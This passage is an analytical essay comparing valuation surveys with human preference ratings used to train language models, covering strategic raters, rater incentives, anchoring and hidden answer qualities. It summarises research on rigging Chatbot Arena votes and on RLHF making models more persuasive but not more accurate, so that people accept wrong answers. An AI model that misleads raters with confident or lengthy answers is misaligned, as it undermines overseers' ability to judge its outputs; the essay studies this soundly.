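Vossler and colleagues tested the theory on 220 volunteers in Quebec, who voted on 12 projects to plant rows of trees along streams or roads. The projects would cost each participant C$10 to C$75. In one group, the researchers picked a project at random and carried it out with a probability equal to its share of yes votes. If it went ahead, everyone in the session had to pay. For a second group, the researchers put the votes into a bag as poker chips and drew one to decide the outcome. A third group knew that it might have to pay but not how the researchers would choose the project. The fourth group paid nothing and knew only that the results would go to policymakers.

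The three paying groups gave statistically similar values. For a 600-metre roadside planting three rows wide, the first group averaged C$45.05, while the group that didn't have to pay averaged C$59.63, or 32 percent more. The size of this gap depended on how far participants believed the authorities would take their choices into account, which they rated from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very strongly). In the group that didn't have to pay, predicted values no longer differed significantly from those of the paying groups once this rating reached about 4. The average rating across the whole experiment was 3.54, so a typical participant's belief in the survey's influence was below that level.

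Few people reported voting strategically. One of the 55 participants in the group that didn't have to pay said that thinking about other people's votes had changed their own. In the group that had to guess the rule, 13 of 52 said so, though some may have been trying to be fair to others. Most people do not seem to look for strategic advantages in an ordinary survey.

The researchers didn't randomly assign participants' beliefs about the survey's influence. People who trust the authorities may also value trees differently. A statistical check found no sign of this, but a group of 55 is small. Zawojska and Krawczyk describe wider problems with relying on consequentiality. Survey scripts often fail to convince people that their answers matter, and researchers can't measure these beliefs objectively.

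Work by Comerford and Lades (2022) suggests that stressing the consequences of survey answers can itself distort them. Someone who would pay $60 for a programme may vote no because the tax would also fall on poorer neighbours. The vote then reflects a sense of responsibility for others rather than the personal value the survey was meant to measure.

### Is a trained model a public good?

The two goldfish poems are not public goods, but the model trained on people's choices between them is closer to being one. One person's use of the model barely reduces what is left for others. But a company can exclude people who don't subscribe, so only a model that anyone can download is fully a public good. Whether the model fully qualifies matters less than the fact that its users share the trained behaviour. Personal settings aside, a rater who wants shorter answers can get them only if other users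 get them too.

Each rating is therefore a tiny contribution to a shared good. If raters think of it that way, some may free-ride by putting in little effort, and others may exaggerate because they expect most raters to disagree with them. But a rater may also see the task as just a job, comparing two texts to satisfy an employer.

The second view is more realistic for hired raters because their stake in each comparison is so small. Suppose 100,000 comparisons together make a model worth $100 a year more to a rater who also uses it. On average, each comparison contributes a tenth of a cent of that benefit, while a minute of careful reading takes 25 cents' worth of the rater's time at $15 an hour. The proof about yes-or-no votes doesn't apply here, because it assumes that respondents already know which option they prefer, and most of a rater's work is finding that out.

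Low effort by itself doesn't show that raters are free-riding, since any employee may cut corners when nobody is watching. An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying what raters believe. If they free-ride, they should work less carefully when they think thousands of others are rating the same kind of answer, and more carefully when they expect to use the model themselves. If they are cutting corners, their effort should depend only on pay and supervision.

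A pairwise comparison resembles a single yes-or-no vote, but in training, each choice also affects how a reward model scores many other answers. A rater who understands this may have a reason to misreport their preference. Suppose a rater enjoys the joking goldfish poem but dislikes jokes in medical advice. They might say they prefer the serious poem to discourage the model from joking elsewhere.

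### Do people answer differently when they are training an AI?

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The researchers told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session, and told 103 others nothing about training. Everyone responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6. The group training the AI rejected more offers of $3 or less than the other group did, but responded no differently to higher offers.

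Participants gave up very little by rejecting an offer. They received 5 percent of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 cost them at most 15 cents. Both groups faced the same cost, so it can't explain the difference between them. A picture of a webcam might explain it. Only the training group saw the picture, which was there to remind them that an AI was learning from them, and some may have behaved more fairly because they felt watched.

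In a second experiment, people still rejected more unfair offers when only others would meet the AI. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same pattern. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The change persisted in a later session, even though the researchers had told participants their responses would no longer train an AI.

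Self-interest doesn't seem to explain the results in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025). Some participants trained an AI that would later respond to their own proposals. They could have profited by teaching it to accept unfair offers, but they continued to reject such offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely on intuitions about fairness when they train an AI.

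These experiments show that people can act differently when they know they are training an AI, much as Comerford and Lades suspect that stressing consequences changes survey answers. The experiments involve a bargaining game, though, so they don't show how people compare written answers. Such a change in ratings could help a developer who wants to know how people think an AI should behave, but mislead one who wants to predict which answers people would choose for themselves.

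### How much could strategic raters distort a model?

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that raters may be strategic or ideologically motivated as well as inattentive. For example, suppose three raters want answers of 200, 200 and 500 words, and the developer uses the average, 300. The third rater can raise the average to 500 by claiming to want 1,100 words. In pairwise comparisons, raters can't name a length, but they can exaggerate by being unnaturally consistent. Someone who slightly prefers long answers might honestly choose them 60 percent of the time. If they choose the long answer every time, the reward model will treat the preference as much stronger.

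Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that a single strategic rater can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad under one existing method. In their example, this rater disagrees with all the others and exaggerates a preference about a feature that has no real value to anyone. This gives the rater enough influence to steer the model on the features that do matter.

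A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. In the example above, the third rater would gain nothing by exaggerating if the method used the median length, because the median would stay at 200 words. But the median also ignores how much that rater might need the longer answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that this kind of loss is unavoidable in general. In the worst case, any strategyproof method with *k* raters achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average value.

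One proposed compromise fits a separate reward function for each rater, takes the median, and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. Under further assumptions, raters then have little to gain from misreporting, and the model approaches the best one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. The method needs many comparisons from each rater, and the proofs assume that raters' values follow a simple linear formula. The proofs cover what determined raters could do, but they don't show how many raters try to manipulate the outcome.

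Exaggeration looks the same as strong conviction unless developers run an experiment to distinguish them. They could tell a random half of raters that most people disagree with their views on a topic. Strategic raters should then choose more consistently on that topic, whereas honest raters should choose as they did before.

### What public leaderboards reveal

Strategic voting is more plausible on public leaderboards, where outsiders can have a large stake in the result. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. According to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), every major AI lab uses the resulting rankings, and the company behind them has reached $100 million in annualised revenue. Gamblers also have a stake. Struct's *Will Mistral have the best AI model* describes a betting market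 with $266,000 in trades whose outcome depended on the Arena ranking on 31 January 2026.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated an attack on the site. A simple classifier could recognise most models from the words in their answers with more than 95 percent accuracy, so an attacker could vote for a favourite even though the names are hidden. Moving one model from second place to first took 696 false votes, which required about 45,000 prompts because the model rarely appeared. The estimate assumes that no defences hinder the attacker, and the site's operators knew of no real attempts at the time.

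*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) describes a method that needs fewer false votes. Because the ranking links all the models, a vote between two others can slightly raise or lower the standing of the model an attacker wants to promote. By rigging these votes too, an attacker could improve that model's rank with only hundreds of false votes, in tests based on about 1.7 million past votes.

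Changing well-chosen votes can affect a ranking far more than changing random ones. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing as little as 0.003 percent of the votes can change which model comes first. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) changed the leader by reversing 3 of 57,477 votes, while random changes hardly affected the overall ranking. So few votes are enough only because the top models are nearly tied, which means two models can swap places without either score changing much.

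Leaderboards make rating data look more fragile than it is. Training uses the size of the gap between scores, so swapping the order of two nearly equal answers does little harm. A hired rater who judges whatever the employer supplies also has fewer opportunities to distort the data than an attacker who writes the prompts and can skip unhelpful pairs. A group of raters with a shared agenda would be more dangerous, because their errors would all point in the same direction.

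### What employers pay raters for

Pay motivates most hired raters more than any influence they have over the model. A rater who earns 50 cents per comparison makes $15 an hour by spending two minutes on each and $30 by spending one. To discourage rushing, employers can hide questions with known answers among the ordinary ones and pay a bonus to raters who get enough of them right.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyse this arrangement. In one version of their model, a rater pays attention to a share θ of the items and flips a coin on the rest. If a careful rater would choose answer A with probability *p*, this rater chooses it with probability

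θ*p* + (1 − θ)/2

Suppose a careful rater gets 90 percent of the hidden questions right, someone who pays attention half the time gets 70 percent, and someone who always guesses gets 50 percent. If the bonus requires at least 8 correct answers out of 10, the three pass about 93, 38 and 5 percent of the time. Requiring all 10 would stop nearly all the guessers, but the careful rater would also fail about two-thirds of the time.

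Adding hidden questions makes passing depend less on luck, but raters can respond by reducing their effort until they only just pass. Liu and colleagues prove that, because of this response, the employer's loss from not observing effort shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of hidden questions. Going from 25 to 100 questions reduces this quantity by a little under 60 percent. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) finds that raising pay steadily with the measured score works better than paying a single bonus. The loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, so the same increase in questions cuts it by 75 percent.

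In an experiment with 90 raters, Liu and colleagues compared realistic hidden questions with obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. Raters who answered all the realistic questions correctly were more accurate on the other items than raters who missed any, and this gap was larger than the one between raters who passed and failed the obvious checks. Realistic questions therefore identify careful raters better. The comparison doesn't show how much more carefully people work when a bonus depends on those questions.

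The hidden questions can also penalize truthful answers. Liu and colleagues use the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident as hidden questions. On most of their six data sets, the model's choices matched human choices on more than 90 percent of these pairs. But if people and the reward model both overvalue length, some hidden questions will have the longer answer wrongly marked as correct. A rater who notices that the longer answer is worse may then lose the bonus, while one who shares the error will pass.

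*How Humans Help LLMs* avoids the need for correct answers by asking raters to judge a random selection of pairs twice. This detects raters who choose at random, because they often contradict themselves, but it can't detect raters who use a consistent shortcut. For example, someone who always chooses the longer answer will make the same choice both times without reading either text.

Paying raters to agree with each other has a similar weakness. A rater who spots a false claim in a well-written answer may choose that answer anyway, expecting others to miss the mistake. Peer prediction refines this idea by scoring raters on how their answers correlate with those of their peers. Truthful answers can earn the highest expected score if the other raters are truthful too. But if the others all judge by length, a rater will usually gain by doing the same.

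Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that the usual guarantee also assumes raters care only about their average score. A rater who needs to reach a threshold for a bonus may prefer a safer strategy with a lower average. For questions with two possible answers, they designed a scoring method that makes answering truthfully the better choice for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to AI models instead of paid raters, and proves that a large and varied pool of participants can make up for differences in their prior beliefs.

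Other schemes are meant for people who care about the result. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) studies payments that make it worthwhile to report truthfully when several parties shape one model. These payments would suit companies that share a model more than they would suit individual raters, and Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical.

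Zawojska and Krawczyk tested choice-matching, which is meant to reward truthful answers even about a hypothetical good. They asked people in Warsaw what extra tax they would pay for solar panels in public spaces, and also asked about a second good that respondents might really buy. Whether a respondent bought the second good could depend on the price named by someone who had given a similar answer about the panels. If people who value one good highly also tend to value the other highly, a respondent who lies about the panels risks being matched with someone whose price doesn't suit them.

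People stated significantly higher values under choice-matching than in an ordinary survey. This makes sense if people understate their values when asked open-ended questions, to keep their future tax down, but it is surprising if the main problem with surveys is exaggeration. Researchers don't know the true values, so they can't be certain that the higher figures are more accurate.

### Personal preference or the employer's standard?

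A survey respondent is the authority on what escort ships are worth to them, but a hired rater often has to apply someone else's standard. Researchers collecting subjective judgments can encourage people to express their own views or ask everyone to apply the same rules. In 2022, Röttger and colleagues called these the descriptive and prescriptive paradigms.

The PRISM study followed the first approach, because its aim was to learn how people's own preferences differ. The instructions OpenAI published in 2022 for the raters of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, lean towards the second. They define helpful, truthful and harmless answers, and say that truth and harmlessness usually matter more than helpfulness. But in borderline cases they tell raters to consider which answer they would rather receive from an assistant. A single data set can therefore contain both kinds of judgment.

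The difference determines what counts as an error:

| What the rater does | If the task asks for personal preference | If the task sets a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses a joking answer they enjoy, although the rules ask for a neutral tone | Valid choice | Error |
| Chooses a neutral answer they like less, because the employer wants it | Error | Correct choice |
| Reads carefully and disagrees with most other raters | Possibly a real difference in taste | Possibly a mistake or an unclear rule |
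| Misses a false claim that would have changed their choice | Error | Error, if the rules require accuracy |
| Follows a rule that gives too much credit for length | Error, if they prefer the shorter answer | Correct choice under a flawed rule |

Hidden questions with fixed answers suit tasks that have a standard for judging answers. When a task asks for personal preference, these questions can penalise raters with unusual tastes, so repeating questions is a fairer way to check raters.

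A clear standard also weakens Hausman's objection that people invent preferences during the interview. Raters don't need an existing preference between two answers if they can apply a rule about accuracy or tone. But if the rule is wrong, careful raters will all make the same mistake, and checking their ratings against the rule will make the mistake more consistent. So developers also have to test the rule against what users need.

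### Warm glow without a cause

In the *Exxon Valdez* survey, voting yes meant supporting the protection of wild birds, and voting no did not. The difference could give people a warm glow or a chance to appear generous in front of the interviewer. For ratings, the effect on the gap between two answers can be written as

(*r*_A − *r*_B) + *w*(*m*_A − *m*_B)

where *m* is how virtuous it feels to choose an answer, and *w* is how strongly that feeling affects the rater. If both answers seem equally virtuous, the second term is zero. Most choices between recipes, pieces of code or goldfish poems should therefore be free of warm glow.

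The effect can remain when one answer looks kinder, fairer or more responsible than the other. Suppose a user asks whether to stop lending money to a brother. One answer gives practical advice, and the other adds a paragraph about the importance of family. A rater may choose the second because it seems more caring, even if they would find the extra paragraph annoying had they asked the question themselves. The same can happen with prompts about charity, health risks and politics. The fairness experiments suggest that the effect could be stronger when raters know their ratings will train a model, because they may feel responsible for what it learns.

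Raters usually work without an interviewer present, so they may feel less pressure to look generous. They may still want to impress an employer who records every choice. If the written standard favours cautious answers, we can't tell from the data whether a rater chose the more cautious answer because they thought it was right or because the job required it.

A developer could separate these motives by giving the same pairs of answers to two randomly chosen groups. One group would pick the ones they wanted to receive themselves, in private, and the other would pick ones to train a public model. If moral self-presentation or a sense of responsibility affects ratings, the groups should differ most on prompts like the one about the brother and hardly at all on recipes.

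## How much does it help that raters can inspect what they judge?

Respondents to the *Exxon Valdez* survey had to trust that the escort ships would prevent a spill, whereas a rater comparing two poems about goldfish can read both. Economists have long suspected that people answer valuation questions badly when they are unfamiliar with the good, so this difference should favour ratings. How much it helps depends on whether seeing something is enough to value it well, and on how much of an AI answer's quality a reader can see.

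### From the Grand Canyon to a hamburger

Cummings and colleagues borrowed an idea from people who make measuring instruments. The maker of a scale can promise that its errors will stay within some limit, provided that people use it under stated conditions, such as a certain range of temperatures. Valuation surveys had no such conditions, so Cummings and colleagues proposed four, which they called Reference Operating Conditions:

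1. Respondents understand the good and are familiar with it.
2. They have already made choices about how much of it to have, or the survey lets them gain that experience.
3. There is little uncertainty.
4. The survey asks what people would pay, not what they would accept.

The first two conditions are modeled on markets, where people buy the same things repeatedly and learn from their mistakes. The third comes from the psychological finding that people who are unsure tend to fall back on rules of thumb. The fourth reflects the very large amounts people demand when surveys ask how much compensation they would want.

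No good meets the first three conditions perfectly. Cummings and colleagues describe a continuum from the existence value of the Grand Canyon to a hamburger. Smog in Los Angeles lies between them. People don't buy clean air directly, but residents know what smog is like, and they know that similar houses cost more where the air is better.

The evidence for these conditions was thin. Cummings and colleagues compared survey values with values economists had inferred from travel costs and house prices, and found a clear difference in only one of 15 cases. But they allowed each figure an error of 50 percent in either direction, so $10 and $28 would count as agreeing. Such comparisons are possible only for goods that affect what people pay for other things, such as travel or housing, and these goods are the most likely to meet the conditions. Nobody had measured how far answers go wrong when a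 good is unfamiliar. A table by Cummings and colleagues lists the conditions that they and other experts had suggested, with a question mark in almost every entry for the error that results from breaking one.

At the Palo Alto conference, Kahneman objected that requiring familiarity wasn't strict enough. People are familiar with the air they breathe, but they may also answer a question about clean air to express what they stand for. Kahneman called this symbolic demand and wanted to restrict surveys to things people use, with as little ideological content as possible.

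The economist V. Kerry Smith had nearly the opposite worry, that people who know a market well may report what a good costs instead of what it is worth to them. Asked to value a loaf of bread, many would think of its supermarket price. Cummings and colleagues replied that this couldn't happen with smog, because someone in Pasadena has no idea how much of the price of a beachside house is due to its air. Smith also argued that economists had no theory of how people answer such questions, so they couldn't say how much a lack of familiarity matters.

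Both objections have counterparts in ratings. A rater comparing two answers about gun control may choose the one that takes the side they agree with over the one that explains the issue better. An experienced rater may choose the answer that looks the way a good AI answer is supposed to look, with a polite opening and tidy headings, without asking which one they would rather have. Familiarity would then make ratings more consistent but less informative about what people want.

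### Where do rating tasks fall?

The fourth condition doesn't apply to ratings, since raters name neither a price nor a compensation. How well a task meets the other three depends on the prompt:

| Prompt | What a rater can judge by reading | What remains uncertain | Rough place on the continuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short poem about a goldfish | Tone, rhythm, humour | Very little | Close to the hamburger |
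| A politer version of an email | Wording and length | How the recipient will react | Fairly close to the hamburger |
| A recipe for lentil soup | Whether the steps are clear | How the soup will taste | In the middle |
| A program that sorts invoices | Layout and comments | Whether it works on unusual invoices | In the middle, if the rater can run it |
| Advice about a rare illness | Tone and clarity | Whether it is true, safe and useful | Close to the Grand Canyon |

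A single data set can contain all five, so asking whether raters as a group have well-formed preferences may be a mistake. The same raters may have well-formed preferences about poems but not about rare illnesses, and the reward model will learn from both kinds of choice without distinguishing between them.

Experience also varies between raters. In the PRISM study, whose participants rated AI responses in late 2023, 10 percent said they were not familiar with language models and 61 percent said they were only somewhat familiar. Far more people use AI now, so a new sample would probably have more practice with chatbots, though that practice wouldn't make them familiar with rare illnesses.

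### A noise that people had already heard

Kahneman took anchoring as a sign that people know too little about a good to put a value on it. If that were the whole explanation, an irrelevant number shouldn't affect how people price something they have just experienced. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested this with an unpleasant sound in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003).

In one experiment, 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology listened to a high-pitched scream through headphones for 30 seconds. A computer then asked some of them whether, hypothetically, they would listen again for 10 cents. It asked others about 50 cents, and a third group got no such question. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. These payments were real. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had asked for less than that price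 heard the sound and received the price drawn. Asking for more than their true minimum therefore couldn't raise the payment people received, but it could make them miss an offer they would have accepted.

People who had first seen 50 cents asked for 59.6 cents on average, and people who had first seen 10 cents asked for 39.8 cents. The gap between the groups didn't close over the nine prices each person named, although they heard the sound again whenever the random price was high enough. People still asked for more to hear longer sounds, averaging 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for a minute across all groups. The ratios between these prices hardly depended on the number they had seen first.

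Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness, and they found it with ordinary products too. They showed 55 business students several goods and asked whether they would buy each one for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. Those with numbers in the highest fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the lowest fifth offered $16. But more than 95 percent valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a better wine above an ordinary one.

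In the sound experiment, at least, ignorance of the good can't explain the anchoring. People knew what the scream was like but had no way of translating it into money, and inspecting it more closely didn't give them one.

### Why comparing is safer than pricing

Raters who choose between two answers don't have to make that translation. The results of an auction show how much trouble this can save. Ariely and colleagues had groups of six to eight people bid for the chance to earn money by listening to the scream. Some had first considered a payment of 10 cents and others a payment of a dollar. Their average bids were:

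| Payment considered first | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $0.24 | $0.38 | $0.67 |
| $1.00 | $0.47 | $1.32 | $2.11 |

If a researcher had asked the upper group only about the full minute and the lower group only about 30 seconds, their answers of 67 cents and $1.32 would have suggested that half a minute of screaming is about twice as bad as a whole minute. But each group asked for more money as the sound got longer, so the error comes entirely from comparing one person's number with another's.

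A pairwise comparison avoids this because the same person judges both answers together, so their general generosity applies to both. Scores out of 100 don't avoid it if different raters score the two answers.

Two further tests by Ariely and colleagues come closer to what raters do. After one experiment, in which social security numbers had again moved people's prices for the sound, participants ranked it among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. The numbers had no detectable effect on the ranking. In another experiment, participants chose between 30 seconds of the sound and 30 seconds with a finger squeezed in a vise. The sound was chosen by 72 percent of those who had started with a low price and 64 percent of those who had started with a high one. This difference was in the direction that anchoring would produce, but it wasn't statistically significant. With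 only 44 participants, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

Their last experiment shows that an arbitrary number can influence people's choices even when no money is involved. In Berkeley, 59 people sampled the annoying sound and a drink made of equal parts Gatorade and vinegar. Ariely and colleagues asked half of them whether they would prefer a medium-sized drink or one minute of the sound, and asked the other half about three minutes. Then everyone made a series of choices between drinks of different sizes and sounds of different lengths. On average, people who had first considered one minute would put up with 82 seconds of the sound to avoid the drink. Those who had first considered three minutes would put up with 162 seconds, about twice as long.

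The kind of comparison a rater has to make matters. If one answer is simply clearer than the other, choosing it is like preferring a short scream to a long one. If one answer is friendlier and the other more precise, the rater has to decide how much each quality counts, and may take those weights from the first examples they see. Developers who put the same worked examples in everyone's instructions could give all raters the same arbitrary weights, which would produce a shared error. This extrapolates from the findings on noise and vinegar, but developers could test it by giving different examples to two random halves of their raters.

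Seeing two things together can also make each one easier to judge. Ariely and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with two imaginary politicians. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drink-driving. People who saw only one candidate thought better of the first, but those who saw both preferred the second, presumably because 1,000 jobs is hard to evaluate without another number to compare it with.

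Raters who see two answers get the same help. One explanation of inflation may seem thorough until the rater reads a second that covers something the first left out. But comparison also has a drawback, because most users see only one answer. A rater may choose answer A for its slightly better title, although nobody reading answer B alone would have wanted a better one.

### How well does anchoring replicate?

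Other researchers have had mixed success in repeating these experiments. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis ran a similar procedure in a UCLA laboratory for *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012). They showed students six goods, including a keyboard, chocolates and a calculator, and had each student generate a random number to use as the first price.

In the original experiment, the correlation between the arbitrary number and the stated price ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. When Fudenberg and colleagues asked 79 students for selling prices, it ranged from −0.11 to 0.21. When they asked 78 students for buying prices, it was close to zero for every good. Such data can be noisy. In the selling experiment, students with the highest numbers asked about three times as much for the calculator as students with the lowest, but in the buying experiment, the students with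 the highest numbers offered about a third less than those with the lowest. Fudenberg and colleagues found no anchoring at all when they used lotteries instead of goods.

Maniadis, Tufano and List also repeated the experiment with the scream. People who had seen the higher number asked for 29 percent more, roughly half the original effect, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers called this a failure to replicate. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) disagreed in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the blog Data Colada. They calculated that the new data were also compatible with an effect much larger than the original. Nearly half of the participants' prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to push them down. They added that one of them finds the effect of social security numbers every year in a class survey.

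According to *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019), irrelevant numbers reliably affect estimates of facts, such as the number of African countries in the United Nations, but studies of what people would pay have given inconsistent results. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) pooled 53 studies of stated buying and selling prices and found a moderate effect on average. A broader meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, reports an effect that remains large after correcting for unpublished studies. But the effect shrinks or disappears when the number is visibly random, when it measures something different from the answer, or when people have money at stake.

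If anchoring on prices is often weak, ratings benefit less from avoiding prices than the first experiments suggest. Kahneman may also have been partly right about familiarity, because a random number barely changed the prices that the students in Los Angeles stated for everyday goods in front of them. The scream was unusual because people knew it perfectly well but had never had any reason to price it.

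*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* also offers some direct evidence on question format. It reports that anchoring vanished in two studies that departed from the usual method and had people mark a visual scale or choose between two alternatives. This fits the idea that anchoring affects choices less than numerical answers. But the researchers changed the format to get faster responses, so speed may have contributed to the result.

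### What reading can't reveal

In all these experiments, people could find out everything they needed to know about the good. An AI answer, unlike a sound, can have many hidden qualities. Economists classify qualities by when buyers can judge them. Buyers can judge some before they buy, such as the colour of a shirt, and others only after use, such as how well the shirt washes. A *credence attribute* is a quality that they can't check even after use. Darby and Karni introduced the idea in 1973 with the example of repairs. A driver whose car runs well after a visit to the garage still doesn't know whether the mechanic needed to replace the part.

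On a page of advice about lower back pain, a rater can see the tone, length and layout at once. The user could learn whether the exercises help by doing them for a month, but may never learn whether they are the safest choice or whether the study mentioned in the second paragraph exists. A rater who only reads the page has to guess at all of these.

Write *s* for the part of an answer's value that the rater can see and *q* for the part they can't. The rater acts on

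(*s*_A − *s*_B) + (*q̂*_A − *q̂*_B)

where *q̂* is the rater's guess at the hidden part. If the guesses are too high as often as they are too low, they only add noise. The trouble starts when raters guess from something visible, such as a confident tone. If they give it too much credit, the error follows a feature of the answer, and training can amplify it.

This can happen even if raters begin with a sensible rule. Suppose that half of a model's answers are confident and half are hesitant, and that 80 percent of the confident ones are true but only 60 percent of the hesitant ones. A rater who can't check the facts will do better by choosing the confident answer. Now suppose that training makes every answer sound confident without changing what it claims. The share of true answers is still 70 percent, but a rater who relies on the old rule will expect 80 percent.

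Respondents to valuation surveys also have to trust what they can't check. But researchers wrote the description of the escort ships to withstand hostile lawyers, and they gave every respondent the same text. In a rating task, the claims come from the output being judged, and training on the ratings then adjusts the model to produce outputs that raters score higher. Errors about hidden qualities could therefore be worse in ratings than in surveys, although ratings have the advantage for everything that a reader can see.

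### Confident, long and persuasive answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write answers in more and less assertive styles and asked crowdworkers to mark the mistakes. Judged against more careful checks by experts, the crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the more assertive answers. The researchers also found early signs that training on human preferences makes a model more assertive.

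In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer to a question about a long passage or a programming task was correct. RLHF made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. People accepted wrong answers more often after RLHF than before it, by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 points for the programs.

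These answers had no credence attributes, since raters could consult the passage and, with enough time, trace what the program did. People still went wrong, because checking takes effort and a convincing answer makes it seem unnecessary. Being able to inspect an answer therefore helps less than it sounds unless raters also have time to do it. The models were small by today's standards and the time limits were tight, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. But current models write longer, more technical answers, which take longer to check.

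Length can mislead people in the same way. Steyvers and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), showed people a model's answers to test questions and asked how likely each was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when its usual explanation came with the answer. Longer explanations made them more confident, though the answers were no more accurate. People's estimates improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to express uncertainty about answers the model had rated unlikely to be right.

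That last result is encouraging because it means people respond to honest signals when they get them. But training on ratings can remove those signals if raters prefer answers without them. Suppose answer A describes the evidence on a diet as mixed, and answer B states one side as fact. If raters choose B, the model will be trained away from the hesitation that would have helped them judge.

### What people rewarded in PRISM

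These experiments used specially prepared answers or a limited set of test questions. *PRISM* better shows what people reward in ordinary use. It recruited participants from many countries, and each held up to seven conversations with AI models. Some conversations could be about anything, while others were about the participant's values or a controversial issue. Up to four models answered the participant's first message, and the participant scored every response.

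In October 2026, Chen, Zheng and Zhu published *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, an analysis of 29,347 of these responses, written by 21 models. They measured twelve features in each. Seven were meant to represent the seven qualities whose importance participants had scored beforehand. For example, phrases urging caution represented safety. The survey had not asked about the other five, which included length and formatting. They then compared responses to the same message from the same person, controlling for which model wrote each response and its position on the screen.

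The table gives some of the results. Each figure is the difference in rating, in points out of 100, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature.

| Feature of the response | Quality it was meant to represent | Difference in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the user's message | Helpfulness and relevance | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
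| Absence of defects such as cut-off text | Good, coherent writing | +1.58 |
| Phrases urging caution | Safety | +0.05 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | None | −2.14 |

Which model wrote a response and where it appeared on the screen accounted for 19.5 percent of the variation between responses to the same message. Adding the seven features that stood for the surveyed qualities raised this to 22.6 percent, and adding the other five instead raised it to 23.1 percent. Length was still linked to higher ratings later in the conversations, when participants compared two responses from the same model, but the difference was smaller, at 1.84 points.

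Participants also scored their favourite response on each of the seven qualities. They rated longer responses as more factual and informative, but these ratings had almost no connection with the study's measure of factual content, which counted numbers and names per hundred words. Likewise, phrases urging caution had almost no connection with how safe participants rated a response.

The PRISM data don't show whether people mistake length for truth, though the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues makes this plausible. Participants judged whether a response was "factual and informative", and a longer response may well be more informative. The typical response had only 57 words, so many probably left out something useful. Nobody checked the claims in these responses, so there is no independent measure of accuracy to compare with the participants' impressions.

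The measures of the seven qualities are also crude. Counting names and numbers is a poor measure of a text's accuracy, so a weak link with ratings may be due to the measure. The researchers tested this by replacing the text features with other participants' opinions of each model. With this measure, people who cared more than others about a quality gave higher ratings to the models that other participants had found strong on it. The link disappeared when the researchers deliberately matched each priority with opinions about a different quality.

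This is good evidence that raters aren't choosing at random and that their priorities are meaningful. They perceive qualities such as safety in similar ways and favour responses that seem to have them. But raters can agree and still be wrong. If most people take a long, well-organised response to be accurate, they will agree about which models are accurate, and developers won't discover any mistakes by comparing raters with one another.

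### Ratings given after the consequences

One remedy is to ask people for ratings after they know how things turned out. This worked in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, because hindsight let raters judge a quality they couldn't see when they read the advice.

The same approach could work for many everyday requests. A user who has cooked the soup can say whether the recipe was good, and a user who has run the program can say whether it sorted the invoices. But these ratings arrive late, and many users will never come back to give them. Chance also affects the result, since even a sensible investment can lose money. Luck should average out over enough ratings, as long as it is unrelated to how the answers are written.

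Waiting doesn't help raters judge credence attributes. Someone who recovers from a cold after following bad advice may rate the advice highly, and someone who reads a false claim about the Ottoman Empire may never find out that it's false. Judging such attributes requires a rater who can check the claim or already knows the subject. A doctor reading advice about a rare illness is much nearer to the hamburger end of the continuum than a layperson reading the same page.

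Developers could measure how much they lose by relying on laypeople. They could randomly split raters into two groups, giving one the usual pairs of answers and the other the same pairs with an expert's fact-check. If the second group chose the longer or more confident answer less often, the difference would estimate how much those features mislead raters who don't have the fact-check.

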